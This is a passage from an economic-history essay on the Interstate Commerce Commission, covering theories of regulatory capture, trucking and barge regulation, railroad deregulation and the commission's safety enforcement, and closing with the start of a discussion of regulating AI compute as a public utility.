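The evidence from long-haul rates is more disputed. In 1965, the economist Paul MacAvoy published a study of the cartels on the trunk lines, the main railroads between Chicago and the Atlantic coast. Gilligan and colleagues place it among the works that credit the commission with sustaining railroad monopolies, a view based on higher and steadier long-haul rates after 1887. They report that Richard Zerbe questioned in 1980 whether the evidence for this view was statistically sound. Thomas Ulen, they add, argued in 1983 that strong, steady demand for transport could have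 raised long-haul rates by making private agreements easier to keep, without the commission's help.

The measured change in rates after 1887 depends on which earlier years are used as the baseline. Robert Porter's 1983 study examined the stability of the Joint Executive Committee, which ran Albert Fink's trunk-line pool. The study covered 1880 to 1886, when cooperation alternated with rate wars. Rates after 1887 will look much higher than those during a rate war, but may look no higher than those during a period of cooperation.

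*The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs* (Blonigen and Cristea, 2013) uses wheat prices, rather than railroads' published rates, to estimate the cost of transport. If wheat sells for 80 cents a bushel in one city and 95 cents in another, traders can profit by moving it as long as shipping costs less than 15 cents a bushel. Their trading narrows the gap, which makes it a rough measure of the cost of transport after any secret rebates. The paper compares the gaps between American cities before and after the Act with those between European cities, which the Act did not affect. This helps to separate the Act's effects from changes in the wheat trade as a whole.

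They found that the Act had no effect on the level of American transport costs but substantially reduced their volatility. They concluded that it helped stabilise cartel prices after a period of price wars.

The steadier prices support part of Kolko's account, but a successful cartel would normally also raise prices, and the level did not change. The cartel may only have replaced alternating high and low prices with a price in between. The ban on secret rebates and the requirement to publish tariffs could also have steadied rates without much of a cartel, and merchants who had to quote prices months ahead would have welcomed steadier rates as much as the railroads did. Wheat prices in cities are also weak evidence about captive shippers in small towns, whose rates the Act was supposed to reduce.

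Blonigen and Cristea's result also seems to conflict with the collapse of the western rate agreement in 1889 and the rebates of the 1890s. Both can be true if rate wars became rarer or milder but did not disappear. Both are also compatible with higher share prices, because share prices in 1887 reflected investors' expectations, while wheat prices reflected what railroads later achieved.

### Why gains do not prove authorship

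Railroad shares rose as the Act approached, as they should have if the railroads had obtained the law for themselves. In that case, members of Congress from the states with the most valuable and profitable railroads should also have favoured it, but they tended to vote against it.

Investors' relief at avoiding a harsher law could explain the difference. The railroad in the earlier example would lose $400,000 a year under Reagan's bill and $100,000 under a weak commission. If investors saw an even chance of Reagan's bill or no law, the share price already reflected an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The shares would rise on news of the compromise, even though the company would still be better off with no law. So the 1887 gains cannot show whether investors liked the Act or only preferred it to what they had feared. This explanation works less well for Prager's results from the 1890s, unless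 investors thought a weakened commission would provoke Congress to pass something worse.

Even a real gain would not prove that the railroads caused the law. Coal companies' shares rose more than those of any railroad group, yet nobody argues that coal companies wrote the Interstate Commerce Act. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry acted deliberately and effectively to change policy, which a historian has to look for in the letters, drafts and testimony.

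An industry average can also hide railroads that gained little or lost. The Iowa group, which included the Burlington, had the smallest estimated gain, too small to distinguish from zero. By 1892 the Burlington's president, Charles Perkins, wanted the commission abolished.

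## How the commission came to protect carriers, 1920 to 1995

By 1950 the railroads had become the most loyal defenders of the Interstate Commerce Commission. That year President Harry Truman sent Congress plans to reorganise six regulatory commissions, each giving more authority to a chairman chosen by the president. Railroad witnesses dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) took the vote as evidence in *The Marasmus of the ICC* that the commission had come to depend on the industry it regulated. Marasmus is a medical term for wasting away, and he thought the dependence was slowly killing the agency.

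### A new purpose in 1920

Earlier laws had required the commission to stop railroads from charging too much or unfairly. The Transportation Act of 1920, which returned the railroads to their owners after wartime federal control, also required it to keep them solvent. The commission now had to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on the value of their property, assuming honest and efficient management and reasonable spending on maintenance. For the first two years, Congress fixed the return at 5.5 per cent and let the commission add half a point for improvements.

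A single target for the whole industry caused a problem because competing railroads had to charge the same rates whatever their costs. Suppose two railroads serve the same cities and each has property worth $20 million. At the going rates, the stronger earns $1.6 million a year, or 8 per cent, and the weaker earns $600,000, or 3 per cent. Together they earn exactly the target of 5.5 per cent, even though the weaker railroad is struggling.

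Congress therefore ordered railroads to give up half of anything they earned above 6 per cent. The stronger railroad in the example would pay $200,000 into a fund from which the commission could lend to weaker lines, and put another $200,000 in its own reserve. This rule revived the old argument about fair value, because a railroad with a higher valuation had less excess to share. In 1929 the Supreme Court ruled for a small railroad that complained the commission had ignored the current cost of building its line. Congress repealed the rule in 1933.

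The other new powers lasted longer. The commission could set minimum rates as well as maximum ones. Railroads needed its permission to build a line, abandon one or issue securities. They could now form pools if the commission approved.

Unlike a maximum rate, which protects shippers, a minimum rate mainly protects other carriers. Together with legal pools and control over new construction, minimum rates gave the railroads most of what Albert Fink had lacked when he tried to hold his pool together in the 1880s. Congress had public reasons for these measures. Rate wars and speculative building had wasted a great deal of money, and the railroads had just failed in wartime. Buck describes the Act as an attempt to build a national system based on fair treatment and open access while keeping private railroads healthy.

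The railroads had asked for minimum rates in 1916, so they probably influenced the law. But a commission that raised rates after 1920 was doing what the law required. Daniel Carpenter suggested judging an agency against its statute, and by that standard higher rates alone do not show that the commission had departed from its mandate.

### Freight rates from 1920 to 1950

Huntington measured the commission's generosity by comparing freight rates with wholesale prices. The commission granted a large increase in 1920, then cut rates by 10 per cent in 1922 after prices collapsed. In 1926 it refused a general increase outright, but did not do so again for the next quarter century. Wholesale prices fell by more than 30 per cent between 1929 and 1932, while the commission slightly raised freight rates. It rejected a petition from shippers for lower rates in 1933 and allowed a general increase of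 10 per cent in 1938.

| Year | Freight rates (1913 = 100) | Wholesale prices (1913 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1924–1929 | about 165 | about 140 |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 |

Huntington oversimplified when he called the gap between the two columns the price of railroad support. The comparison starts from 1913, when the commission was refusing increases that the railroads probably needed, so part of the gap may be recovery from a low base. Railroads also have fixed costs that do not shrink in a depression. If the illustrative line loses half its 500,000 tons, each remaining ton must contribute $4 instead of $2 to fixed costs, and the break-even price rises from $3 to $5 just as other prices are falling.

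After 1945 the gap closed. Huntington counted it as a favour to the railroads that rates kept pace with inflation, because regulated prices usually lag behind. He could fairly point to the First World War, when the same commission resisted increases through most of the inflation. Even so, rates are his weakest evidence, and the commission's treatment of trucks and barges is harder to defend.

### Trucks under railroad rules

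By the 1930s truckers could use public roads to undercut the railroads' published rates. In 1932 the commission endorsed regulation, although it admitted that there was "substantially no demand" for regulating truck charges to protect shippers. The demand came mainly from railroads, which wanted minimum rates for trucks.

Railroad representatives helped to draft the bills that followed. Farm organisations and most truckers opposed them, though a group of long-distance trucking companies supported them from the start. The American Trucking Associations agreed only after being assured that a separate bureau would enforce the law. The commission later took away many of that bureau's functions.

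The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 required interstate trucking companies that served the general public to obtain a certificate from the commission and follow a published tariff. A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could contest this before the commission. Companies already in business had a right to continue under a "grandfather clause". Huntington reports that the commission read the clause narrowly, refusing many working truckers altogether and limiting others to particular goods, customers or territories. Existing operators therefore gained protection against newcomers only if the commission approved their claims under the clause.

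The commission also favoured railroads over truckers when they competed on price. From 1937 to 1940 a trucker who wanted to cut a rate had to prove that the cut was justified, while a railroad did not. Congress made the two rules identical in 1938, but the commission kept treating them differently. It also applied different tests of cost. Suppose carrying one more ton costs the railroad $1, while a trucker's full cost is $2.50 a ton. The commission would let the railroad charge $1.50, since any price above $1 helped to pay for its track. It would not let the trucker charge less than $2.50, even if running the truck cost only $2.20 of that.

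Hadley would have approved of the railroad's price, but by the same reasoning the trucker should have been free to go down to $2.20. The commission did not even hold the railroads to their own lenient test. Trucks competed hardest for small shipments, and railroad rates on those shipments admittedly did not cover costs. In 1940 the commission let southern railroads cut their rates on some 3,500 kinds of goods without suspending the cuts for investigation.

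In 1940 Congress put inland barges under the commission too. Again the railroads supported the change and the barge lines opposed it. This time the law required the commission to give "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation". Railroads nevertheless charged more to carry grain onward from Chicago if it had arrived by barge. The Supreme Court struck down those rates in 1947, but Huntington found that the commission kept allowing similar rates on other traffic.

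The barge cases come closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than anything in the record of 1887. Congress had declared what the public was owed, the commission departed from it in the railroads' favour, and the railroads had campaigned for years to have the commission regulate their competitors.

### An agency in need of friends

Huntington attributed the change to the commission's need for political support. An agency must have more supporters than opponents to keep its powers, budget and independence. Until the First World War, the ICC's supporters were the farmers and shippers who had demanded its creation. Shippers lost interest once the commission had ended the worst discrimination, and farmers were losing political influence as the country moved to the cities. The railroads had meanwhile decided to live with regulation, as Richard Olney had advised. The commission turned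 to them for support because they were the one group that still cared intensely about what it did.

The railroads supported the commission. They opposed moving any of its functions to a government department and backed extending its regulation to trucking and water transport. In 1948 they won a law that let the commission exempt their joint rate-setting from the antitrust laws. In 1950 their association proposed giving the commission responsibility for every federal transport activity, including road building.

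But Huntington overstated his best example. He wrote that railroad support had saved the ICC from the kind of plan that took effect at five other commissions. His own footnote records that the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission that day, by 50 to 23. He supposed that senators wanted their votes to seem consistent. The contrast is clearer in committee, where senators considered four nearly identical plans and recommended rejecting only the one for the ICC.

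In *The ICC Re-examined*, a 1953 exchange with two critics, Huntington said he had described who gained from the commission's policies but had not judged whether they were wise. Charles Morgan, a research analyst at the commission, answered that the two could not be separated, because refusing a rate increase that a railroad needs to provide adequate service does shippers no good. Morgan also listed matters on which the railroads had lost or complained: the commission restricted their use of trucks, mostly refused them special rates for trainloads, and severely cut the capital of bankrupt lines. The other critic, C. Dickerman Williams, a former Commerce Department lawyer, cited a newspaper report that the commission was opposing a bill to speed up railroad rate increases while the Secretary of Commerce supported it.

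These examples show that the agency could still say no, though they do not undo the pattern in the truck and barge cases, where the railroads gained and others lost. But because Huntington declined to say what the public interest was, his evidence cannot by itself prove capture in the strict sense.

He also understated how much his theory depends on the Act of 1920. Support can explain why the commission leaned toward the railroads when it had a choice. It had much less choice about the general level of rates, because Congress had already told it to look after the industry's earnings.

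### Ageing and acquisition

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, proposed a more general explanation in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that commissions pass through a life cycle. A commission begins in response to public anger, and in its youth it fights the industry zealously but without much skill. Then the public stops paying attention. The commission, now dealing mostly with the companies, relies on them for information and settles into precedent and routine. By old age it mainly protects the existing order. Bernstein used the ICC as his clearest case and thought it had lost its vitality by the 1920s.

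The ICC did not decide complaints from the mid-1930s about joint barge and railroad rates until July 1948, and the delay suited the railroads. A staff study for a government commission on reorganisation found that the ICC's procedures had become more formal as its workload grew and more lawyers specialised in its cases. Barge companies and small shippers could hardly afford years of hearings, so the agency heard most from those who could.

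The order of events fits Bernstein's life-cycle theory less well. The ICC was friendliest to railroads in its first years and toughest about 25 years after its founding. Commissioners' careers do not follow the cycle either. Aldace Walker left to run a railroad association when the agency was two years old. The theory also does not predict that new commissioners would begin dismantling the system themselves in the late 1970s.

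The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries seek and obtain regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Politicians supply what the companies want in return for votes and money. An industry typically wants subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new entrants, and restraints on substitutes for its product.

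Trucks were the substitute for railroads, and the 1935 Act restrained them. The Act fits Stigler's account well, since the railroads asked for it and the supposed beneficiaries did not. Stigler pointed out that the number of licensed interstate truckers had fallen steadily while the trucking business grew.

But the industry that acquired this regulation did not keep the benefit. Most truckers had fought the Act, but those who obtained certificates were then sheltered from new competition. By the 1970s the trucking associations and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, were its strongest defenders. Stigler's theory also does not easily explain why Congress loosened trucking regulation in 1980 over the opposition of both, since they were the kind of small, well-organised groups that should have won under the theory.

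### Bankrupt under a protector

The railroads did very badly under the commission's protection, which is awkward for all these explanations. In 1938 some of the largest systems did not earn enough to cover their operating expenses and taxes. The Second World War brought them traffic and profits, but the decline resumed afterwards. The commission approved the 1968 merger of the Pennsylvania and the New York Central, Fink's old adversaries in the rate wars, on condition that they take in the bankrupt New Haven Railroad. The combined company, Penn Central, went bankrupt in June 1970, in what was then the largest corporate failure in American history.

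Buck reports that by the late 1970s bankrupt companies ran more than a fifth of the nation's track. Railroads earned around 2.5 per cent on their investment, compared with 15 per cent in manufacturing. They had put off about $5.4 billion of maintenance, and in 1976 trains had to slow down on nearly a sixth of the network, usually because the track was in poor repair.

Trucks did most of the damage to the railroads. Railroads had always relied on customers with no alternative, and roads built with public money gave many of those customers one. Suppose a trucker offers $4 a ton to carry the illustrative line's 200,000 captive tons, for which the railroad has been charging $5.25 a ton. If the railroad keeps its price, it loses that traffic and has only the $150,000 from its competitive traffic to put toward fixed costs of $1,000,000. If it matches the trucker's price, it has $750,000 to put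 toward them, which is still not enough.

A railroad in that position would want to cut some rates quickly and close its worst lines, but the commission's procedures made both slow. In the early 1960s the Southern Railway introduced large hopper cars that could carry grain much more cheaply, and wanted to lower its rates by part of the saving. Barge lines objected, and the commission took about four years to let the reductions stand. In 1963 two western railroads sought to buy the failing Rock Island line. The commission took ten years to produce a nonbinding proposal, and the Rock Island went bankrupt in 1975.

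By the 1960s the commission was often keeping railroad rates high to benefit barges and trucks, as the hopper-car dispute shows, so it was not simply serving the railroads. Huntington's reasoning can explain this, since truckers had become valuable allies, but he had described an agency unable to adapt in this way.

The railroads could have captured the ICC and still gone bankrupt, because the protection an industry obtains can turn out to be useless or harmful. Control over prices could not create traffic, and high minimum rates may even have sped the railroads' decline by making it easier for truckers to undercut them. Buck adds causes that had little to do with the ICC, including poor management at Penn Central and the movement of industry away from the Northeast, where railroads were most concentrated. Unions also kept "firemen" on trains long after the steam engines whose fires they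 tended were gone.

Some groups did benefit. Trucking companies could sell their certificates for large sums because the certificates sheltered holders from competition. Their drivers shared the gain. The economist Nancy Rose estimated in 1987 that the pay premium for union drivers over non-union drivers fell from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent after trucking deregulation. Small towns kept rail services that lost money, and farmers kept an exemption for trucks carrying their crops. Railroad shareholders did worse than nearly all of these groups, although a commission captured by the railroads should have enriched them. Other shippers paid for much of this, and some of the cost benefited nobody, as when truckers without authority to carry goods home had to drive back empty.

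### The Staggers Act and the end of the commission

By then, economists largely agreed that transport needed less regulation. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who saw the ICC as the organiser of a cartel, agreed. Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter both appointed commissioners who shared that view. Congress began to loosen railroad regulation in 1976, and went much further with the Staggers Rail Act of 1980.

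The Staggers Act let railroads set most rates freely. The commission could review a rate only if the railroad faced no effective competition for the traffic. Railroads could also sign confidential contracts with individual shippers, outside the commission's control, and the number of contracts grew tenfold between 1982 and 1985. The Act set short deadlines for decisions on abandoning lines and made mergers easier.

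Private contracts restored something close to the secret rebates that the 1887 Act had banned. "We're going back to 1887," the leader of one shippers' association complained.

The first fifteen years were nonetheless a success by the usual measures. The largest railroads' revenue for carrying a ton one mile fell from about 2.9 cents in 1980 to 2.4 cents in 1995, a drop of roughly half after inflation. The freight they moved per employee more than tripled. Train accidents per mile travelled fell by more than half during the 1980s.

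The Act did not cause all of this improvement. Long trains of western coal, which are cheap to run, made up a growing share of traffic and pulled down the average rate. Accidents had started to fall before 1980. Productivity rose partly because railroads cut jobs and closed lines, and the figures leave out the people who lost by this. But the improvement was too large and too broad for changes in traffic to explain it all, and it followed a decade in which much of the industry was close to collapse.

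The commission had less and less to do. Congress removed most of its remaining control over truck rates in 1994, then abolished it at the end of 1995 and gave its surviving railroad powers to a smaller agency, the Surface Transportation Board. Huntington had warned in 1952 that the commission would waste away if it kept relying on the railroads, but it lasted another 43 years and ended because Congress no longer wanted most of its work done.

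### Profits without better service

Buck argues that deregulation restored the railroads' profits but wrongly gave them the power to neglect their customers. There were forty large railroads in 1980 and six by the time he wrote. Two railroads controlled at least 80 per cent of the freight market in the East, and two others controlled at least that share in the West. Rates rose by almost 30 per cent after inflation between 2005 and 2022.

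He puts much of the blame on "precision scheduled railroading", a method of running fewer and longer trains with fewer workers. Investors pressed railroads to adopt it in order to reduce their operating ratio, the share of revenue spent on running the business. CSX, one of the two main railroads in the Southeast, adopted the method in 2017. Between 2016 and 2018 it cut capital spending by 36 per cent and its workforce by 16 per cent, and its operating ratio fell from about 69 to 60 per cent. In the summer of 2017 trains slowed, accidents rose, and some factories nearly shut down waiting for shipments that were weeks late.

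Small communities lost the most. By the mid-1990s railroads had withdrawn from more than 150 places with over 10,000 inhabitants. The largest railroads' combined network shrank from almost 165,000 miles in 1980 to about 91,000 in 2022. Buck also attributes this decline to abandonment, but that overstates the role of abandonment, because these railroads sold many lines to smaller companies that still run them.

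The timing also weakens the broader argument. Rates fell for some twenty years after the Staggers Act before they began to rise, so free pricing alone cannot explain the increase. The mergers are a more likely cause. In 1996 the new Board let the Union Pacific buy the Southern Pacific, which left much of the West with two railroads or one, and called the objections "greatly overstated". Service broke down within about a year. A stricter merger policy might have kept most of the gains of the 1980s and avoided some of the later harm.

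Buck's remedy is a duty that survived deregulation, the railroad's obligation to provide service "on reasonable request". Courts have held that a railroad may not refuse merely because the business would be inconvenient or unprofitable. In practice the duty has little effect because it does not cover private contracts or the many goods that regulators have exempted. By one official estimate, 75 to 85 per cent of traffic lies outside the Board's control. Shippers brought only 52 rate cases between 1996 and early 2022.

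The Board could change much of this without a new law. Buck would have it cancel some exemptions and presume that a shipper who asks for service should get it, so that a railroad would have to justify a refusal. He would also have the duty cover unreasonable cuts in capacity that harm service. He concedes that the duty is a poor tool for helping towns that have already lost their line, since it protects shippers rather than places.

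An obligation to carry unprofitable traffic helped ruin railroads in the 1960s, and a stronger duty could do so again if the Board set it without regard to cost. But the largest railroads earned $344 billion in net income from 2010 to 2023 and paid almost $270 billion of it to shareholders, so they could now afford to provide a good deal more service before risking insolvency.

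## The commission's record as a safety regulator

The dispute over whether railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission has mostly concerned rates and competition. But from 1893 to 1967 the commission also enforced federal safety law against the same companies. That record lets researchers check whether an agency that favoured an industry in one field also favoured it in another.

### Coupling cars by hand

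Around 1890, brakemen still joined most freight cars by hand. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a slot and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, he climbed along the roofs of the moving cars and tightened each brake. In the government history *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, McDonald (1993) writes that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. Makers of artificial limbs advertised specifically to railroad workers.

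In 1893 one railroad worker in 28 was injured and one in 320 died. Among trainmen, the crews who did the coupling and braking, one in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen that year and injured 8,753.

American trainmen died at twice the rate of British ones in 1889. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, attributes the difference partly to long distances and thin traffic, which led American companies to build cheaply and use few signals. American lines also carried mostly freight, which was more dangerous to handle than passenger traffic. Accidents also cost employers little, because courts usually rejected an injured worker's claim if he had accepted the risk, if he was partly at fault, or if a fellow employee had caused the injury. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200, which would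 put the industry's cost for the coupling deaths of 1893 at about $62,000.

### Why one deadline for everyone mattered

Better equipment already existed. By about 1887, George Westinghouse had adapted his air brake to long freight trains and Ely Janney had developed an automatic coupler. Railroads began to install both after 1888 because they made the work faster as well as safer.

A railroad that installed automatic couplers early paid for them at once but gained little until other railroads installed them too. Most of the country's railroads had adopted a uniform track gauge in 1886, which, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, turned hundreds of incompatible lines into a national network. Cars from different companies were now constantly coupled together, and a coupler worked automatically only with a matching one. If cars meet at random and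 a quarter of them have matching couplers, only about 6 per cent of couplings are automatic. If 90 per cent of cars have them, 81 per cent of couplings are automatic.

In March 1893 the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. It gave every interstate railroad until January 1, 1898, to comply. From then on, cars in interstate traffic had to couple on impact, and workers had to be able to uncouple them without going between the cars. Each train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive.

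Six years after banning railroads from making agreements on traffic, Congress invited them to agree on one technical standard, the height of the drawbar, which holds the coupler. The American Railway Association could set the height, and the commission would set it only if the association failed to. The commission adopted the association's figure in June 1893.

Each violation carried a penalty of $100, and the commission had to report any violation it learned of to federal prosecutors. Under the Act, a worker hurt by illegal equipment also no longer lost his claim just because he had known about the equipment and stayed in the job.

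The commission could extend the deadline "for good cause" after a full hearing. Railroads asked for more time, and the commission postponed full compliance until August 1, 1900, more than two and a half years after the original deadline. The table gives McDonald's figures for deaths and injuries from coupling and uncoupling, with rates calculated from them.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
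|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1895 | 157,731 | 189 | 6,077 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The law did not cause all of this decline. Deaths fell from 310 to 181 between 1893 and 1894, when a depression had cut traffic and the deadline was still years away. Better evidence of the law's effect is the 60 per cent drop in the injury rate between 1899 and 1901, as the final deadline passed. Fitting new couplers to the last cars would have made the most difference whenever it happened, but the deadline is the most likely reason that railroads did it then.

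The average injury rate from 1901 to 1908 was about 60 per cent lower than from 1894 to 1900, but the death rate was only 20 per cent lower. The *Railway Age Gazette*, a trade journal, suggested that better reporting had hidden some of the improvement. That is hard to accept for deaths, which are harder to leave out of a report than injuries. The growth of traffic after the depression may explain more than better reporting does.

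These averages also allow a rough estimate of the harm caused by the commission's extensions. If coupling had been as safe from 1898 to 1900 as it was over the next eight years, about 100 fewer trainmen would have died and 7,500 fewer would have been injured. The estimate assumes that the railroads could have met the original deadline, which some probably could not.

The overall death rate among trainmen rose even though coupling became safer. According to Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen between 1895 and 1901, and deaths from falls and overhead obstructions, the main dangers of braking by hand, fell from 2.44 to 2.03. But deaths from all other causes rose from 2.81 to 4.54.

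### Accident reports, working hours and boilers

Congress then passed a series of narrow laws, each aimed at a known danger. A 1903 amendment closed a loophole by extending the 1893 rules to all cars on interstate railroads, whether or not the car was crossing a state line. It also required power brakes on half the cars in every train and let the commission raise the share. The commission raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

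Accident statistics had helped produce the first of these laws. Aldrich credits the commission's earliest figures, published in 1889 and 1890, with showing conclusively how dangerous coupling and braking were. From 1901 railroads had to report accidents directly to the commission. The Accident Reports Act of 1910 required them to report under oath every collision, derailment or other train accident that caused injury or damage. It also let the commission investigate serious accidents and summon witnesses. The railroads disliked reporting but preferred one federal system to many state ones, and they helped work out its terms.

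The new reports made the railroads look far more dangerous. Recorded injuries to employees rose from 75,006 in 1909 to 171,417 in 1913, while recorded deaths rose from 2,610 to 3,715. Most of the extra injuries were probably minor ones that companies had not counted before. Comparing injury totals from before and after 1910 would therefore wrongly suggest that regulation had more than doubled injuries.

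The Hours of Service Act of 1907 limited train crews to 16 consecutive hours of work and required at least 10 hours of rest afterward. Telegraph operators and others who sent or received train orders could work up to 9 hours a day at offices that never closed and 13 at offices open only in the daytime. The railroads opposed the law as expensive and unnecessary, especially at harvest time. The commission, however, had named long hours as a major cause of accidents in its annual reports for 1904 and 1905.

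Railroads killed nearly twelve thousand passengers, workers and others in 1907, according to the publisher's summary of Aldrich (2010), *Death Rode the Rails*. Employee deaths then fell by more than 40 per cent in two years. But the railroads shed over 200,000 workers in the recession year of 1908, and by 1913 deaths had risen above the 1908 level. These totals do not show how many lives shorter hours saved.

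In 1911 Congress required the inspection of locomotive boilers, and in 1915 it extended inspection to the rest of the locomotive despite long and vigorous opposition from the industry. Boiler accidents killed 86 people in 1915 and 12 in 1935, a fall of 86 per cent. The Depression had left fewer trains running by then, but traffic had fallen by much less than that. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, found that federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, partly because it helped companies deal with the fact that the people responsible for a locomotive did not always do what their employer wanted. The gains came at a high cost and stagnated after 1932.

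### How much the law achieved

About 25 in every 10,000 railroad employees died at work in 1907, compared with 10 in 1923 and 5 in 1931. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a survey from the late 1970s, attributes much of the decline to the early safety laws. Aldrich agrees about couplers and air brakes but thinks the later equipment rules together had little effect because they dealt with rather minor risks. Even if inspection had prevented every boiler death in 1915, for example, the lives saved would have equaled only 4 per cent of the employees killed that year.

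Aldrich gives more weight to the cost of accidents. A federal law of 1908 made it easier for injured railroad workers to win damages, and the cost of a death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Large companies then set up safety departments and began to look for hazards that no statute covered. Also in 1908, the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could not escape liability for defective safety equipment by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

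His explanation fits the steady decline after 1910 better than equipment rules do, but it cannot explain the fall in coupling injuries, which came years before the liability law.

The 1893 Act succeeded largely because it dealt with one common danger, and the remedy was already on sale and saved railroads money once they all used it. An inspector could see whether a car had a working coupler, so a small staff could enforce the rule. The commission appointed its first safety inspector in 1896 and had only 25 in 1908, one for every 11,000 trainmen.

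The commission could do very little where Congress had not specified a remedy, because it had no general authority over railroad safety. An inspector who noticed dangerous track could point it out to the company but could not force the company to repair it.

This piecemeal method could be slow, as it was with signals. In a block system, the railroad divides its line into sections and lets only one train into each section at a time. The commission called for a law requiring block signals in 1903. Congress ordered a study in 1906, and a board of experts spent five years on tests before recommending compulsory signals in 1912. Congress gave the commission the power to require automatic train control in 1920, and in 1922 the commission ordered 49 railroads to install it on busy lines.

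### The same agency in two fields

The commission's safety enforcement depended less on persuading judges than its work on rates did, because the law on couplers left much less to argue about than a duty to charge reasonable rates. The Maximum Rate Case of 1897 did not affect the commission's safety duties.

McDonald describes the commission's approach to safety as cooperative from the start, which could mean that it was lenient. The best evidence of leniency is the extensions to 1900, which the commission granted at the railroads' request and which left workers at risk for longer. The extensions still would not prove regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because Congress had allowed them and a railroad waiting for equipment might have had good cause.

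Most of the later evidence suggests that the commission was willing to oppose the railroads on safety. It raised the requirement for power brakes twice and spoke out against long working hours when the railroads were defending them. In June 1947 it ordered block signals wherever freight trains could exceed 49 miles an hour or passenger trains 59. Railroads had to pay for the signals or run their trains more slowly, even though, according to Huntington, the commission relied on them for political support at the time.

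Huntington's own theory may explain the difference. Shippers had lost interest in the commission's work on rates, but railroad workers remained interested in safety. Their unions had grown partly out of funds for injured men and their families, and in 1993 McDonald still called the unions the leading supporters of stronger regulation. So on safety, the commission always faced an organised group whose interests were opposed to the companies'.

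Rate regulation may have damaged safety in another way. Restrictive rate policy was one cause of the low earnings that led railroads to put off track maintenance. Meanwhile, the average freight car's capacity rose from 53.7 tons in 1955 to 72.9 tons in 1975, so heavier loads were wearing out neglected track. *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, a statistical study, associates partial economic deregulation with better safety. It also finds that safety rules were most closely associated with improvement while economic regulation was weakening the railroads' incentive to operate safely. In a later book on the years 1965 to 2015, Aldrich credits both deregulation and stronger federal safety rules with improving safety. An agency could therefore make railroads more dangerous through its rate decisions even if its safety inspectors did their jobs well.

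### The move to the Department of Transportation

President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress in March 1966 to create a Department of Transportation. His message, printed in the Congressional Record as *Transportation* (1966), proposed moving the commission's safety work to the new department and leaving rates and other economic regulation where they were. Johnson wanted to coordinate safety programmes scattered across the government, and he did not accuse the commission of favouring railroads. He was much more concerned with roads, where 49,000 people had died the year before, than with railroads, where 2,300 had.

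Many witnesses wanted the commission to keep its safety functions, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Establishing a Department of Transportation, and for Other Purposes* (1966), supported transferring them to the new department. The committee worried about political influence from the department's secretary rather than from the railroads, so it proposed leaving safety decisions to specialist administrators whom the secretary could not overrule.

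The committee also recognized that dividing the work would leave the commission without its own safety investigators, even though it would still have to judge whether companies applying to carry freight were safe. The committee therefore added a duty for the secretary to investigate applicants' safety records and give the commission the results.

On April 1, 1967, the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the new Department of Transportation, took over railroad safety, including the rules for explosives and other dangerous freight. The transfer is weak evidence that one agency cannot regulate both prices and safety, because Congress was mainly reorganising transport as a whole. It also did not close the gaps in the law. Congress did not give the new regulator authority over all areas of railroad safety, including track, until 1970.

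Accidents kept increasing for a time, and 1973 was the worst year since 1957. The Federal Railroad Administration had no rates to set, but it continued the commission's cooperative approach and usually hired former railroad employees as inspectors. In 1974 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended a ban on alcohol and drugs for workers on duty. The Federal Railroad Administration chose instead to work on voluntary measures with the companies and unions. A study it sponsored classed 23 per cent of operating employees as problem drinkers, yet the agency did not issue a binding rule until 1985, after a series of fatal accidents.

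## Proposals to regulate AI compute as a public utility, and the economic objections

Railroad regulation rested on the idea that some businesses are too important to others to be free to choose their customers and prices. Legal scholars now apply this idea to AI, and some AI executives use its language. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) discusses the remark and explains what treating a business as a utility has meant in American law.

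Lawmakers never used a fixed test to decide which businesses to regulate as public utilities. They applied utility rules to railroads, pipelines, telephones and banks, and at times to blacksmiths, wharves and slaughterhouses. Sitaraman sees overlapping similarities among these businesses. Many other activities depended on them, and they mostly sold services, which customers cannot trade among themselves as they can goods. Factors such as economies of scale or the cost of changing suppliers also weakened competition.

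Besides low prices, lawmakers wanted the rules to bring reliable service, no favouritism between similar customers, and networks that reached the whole country. Sitaraman's list also includes preventing destructive competition, which is what Albert Fink wanted from his railroad pool. The utility tradition has therefore offered something to suppliers as well as customers.

### What supporters want at each layer

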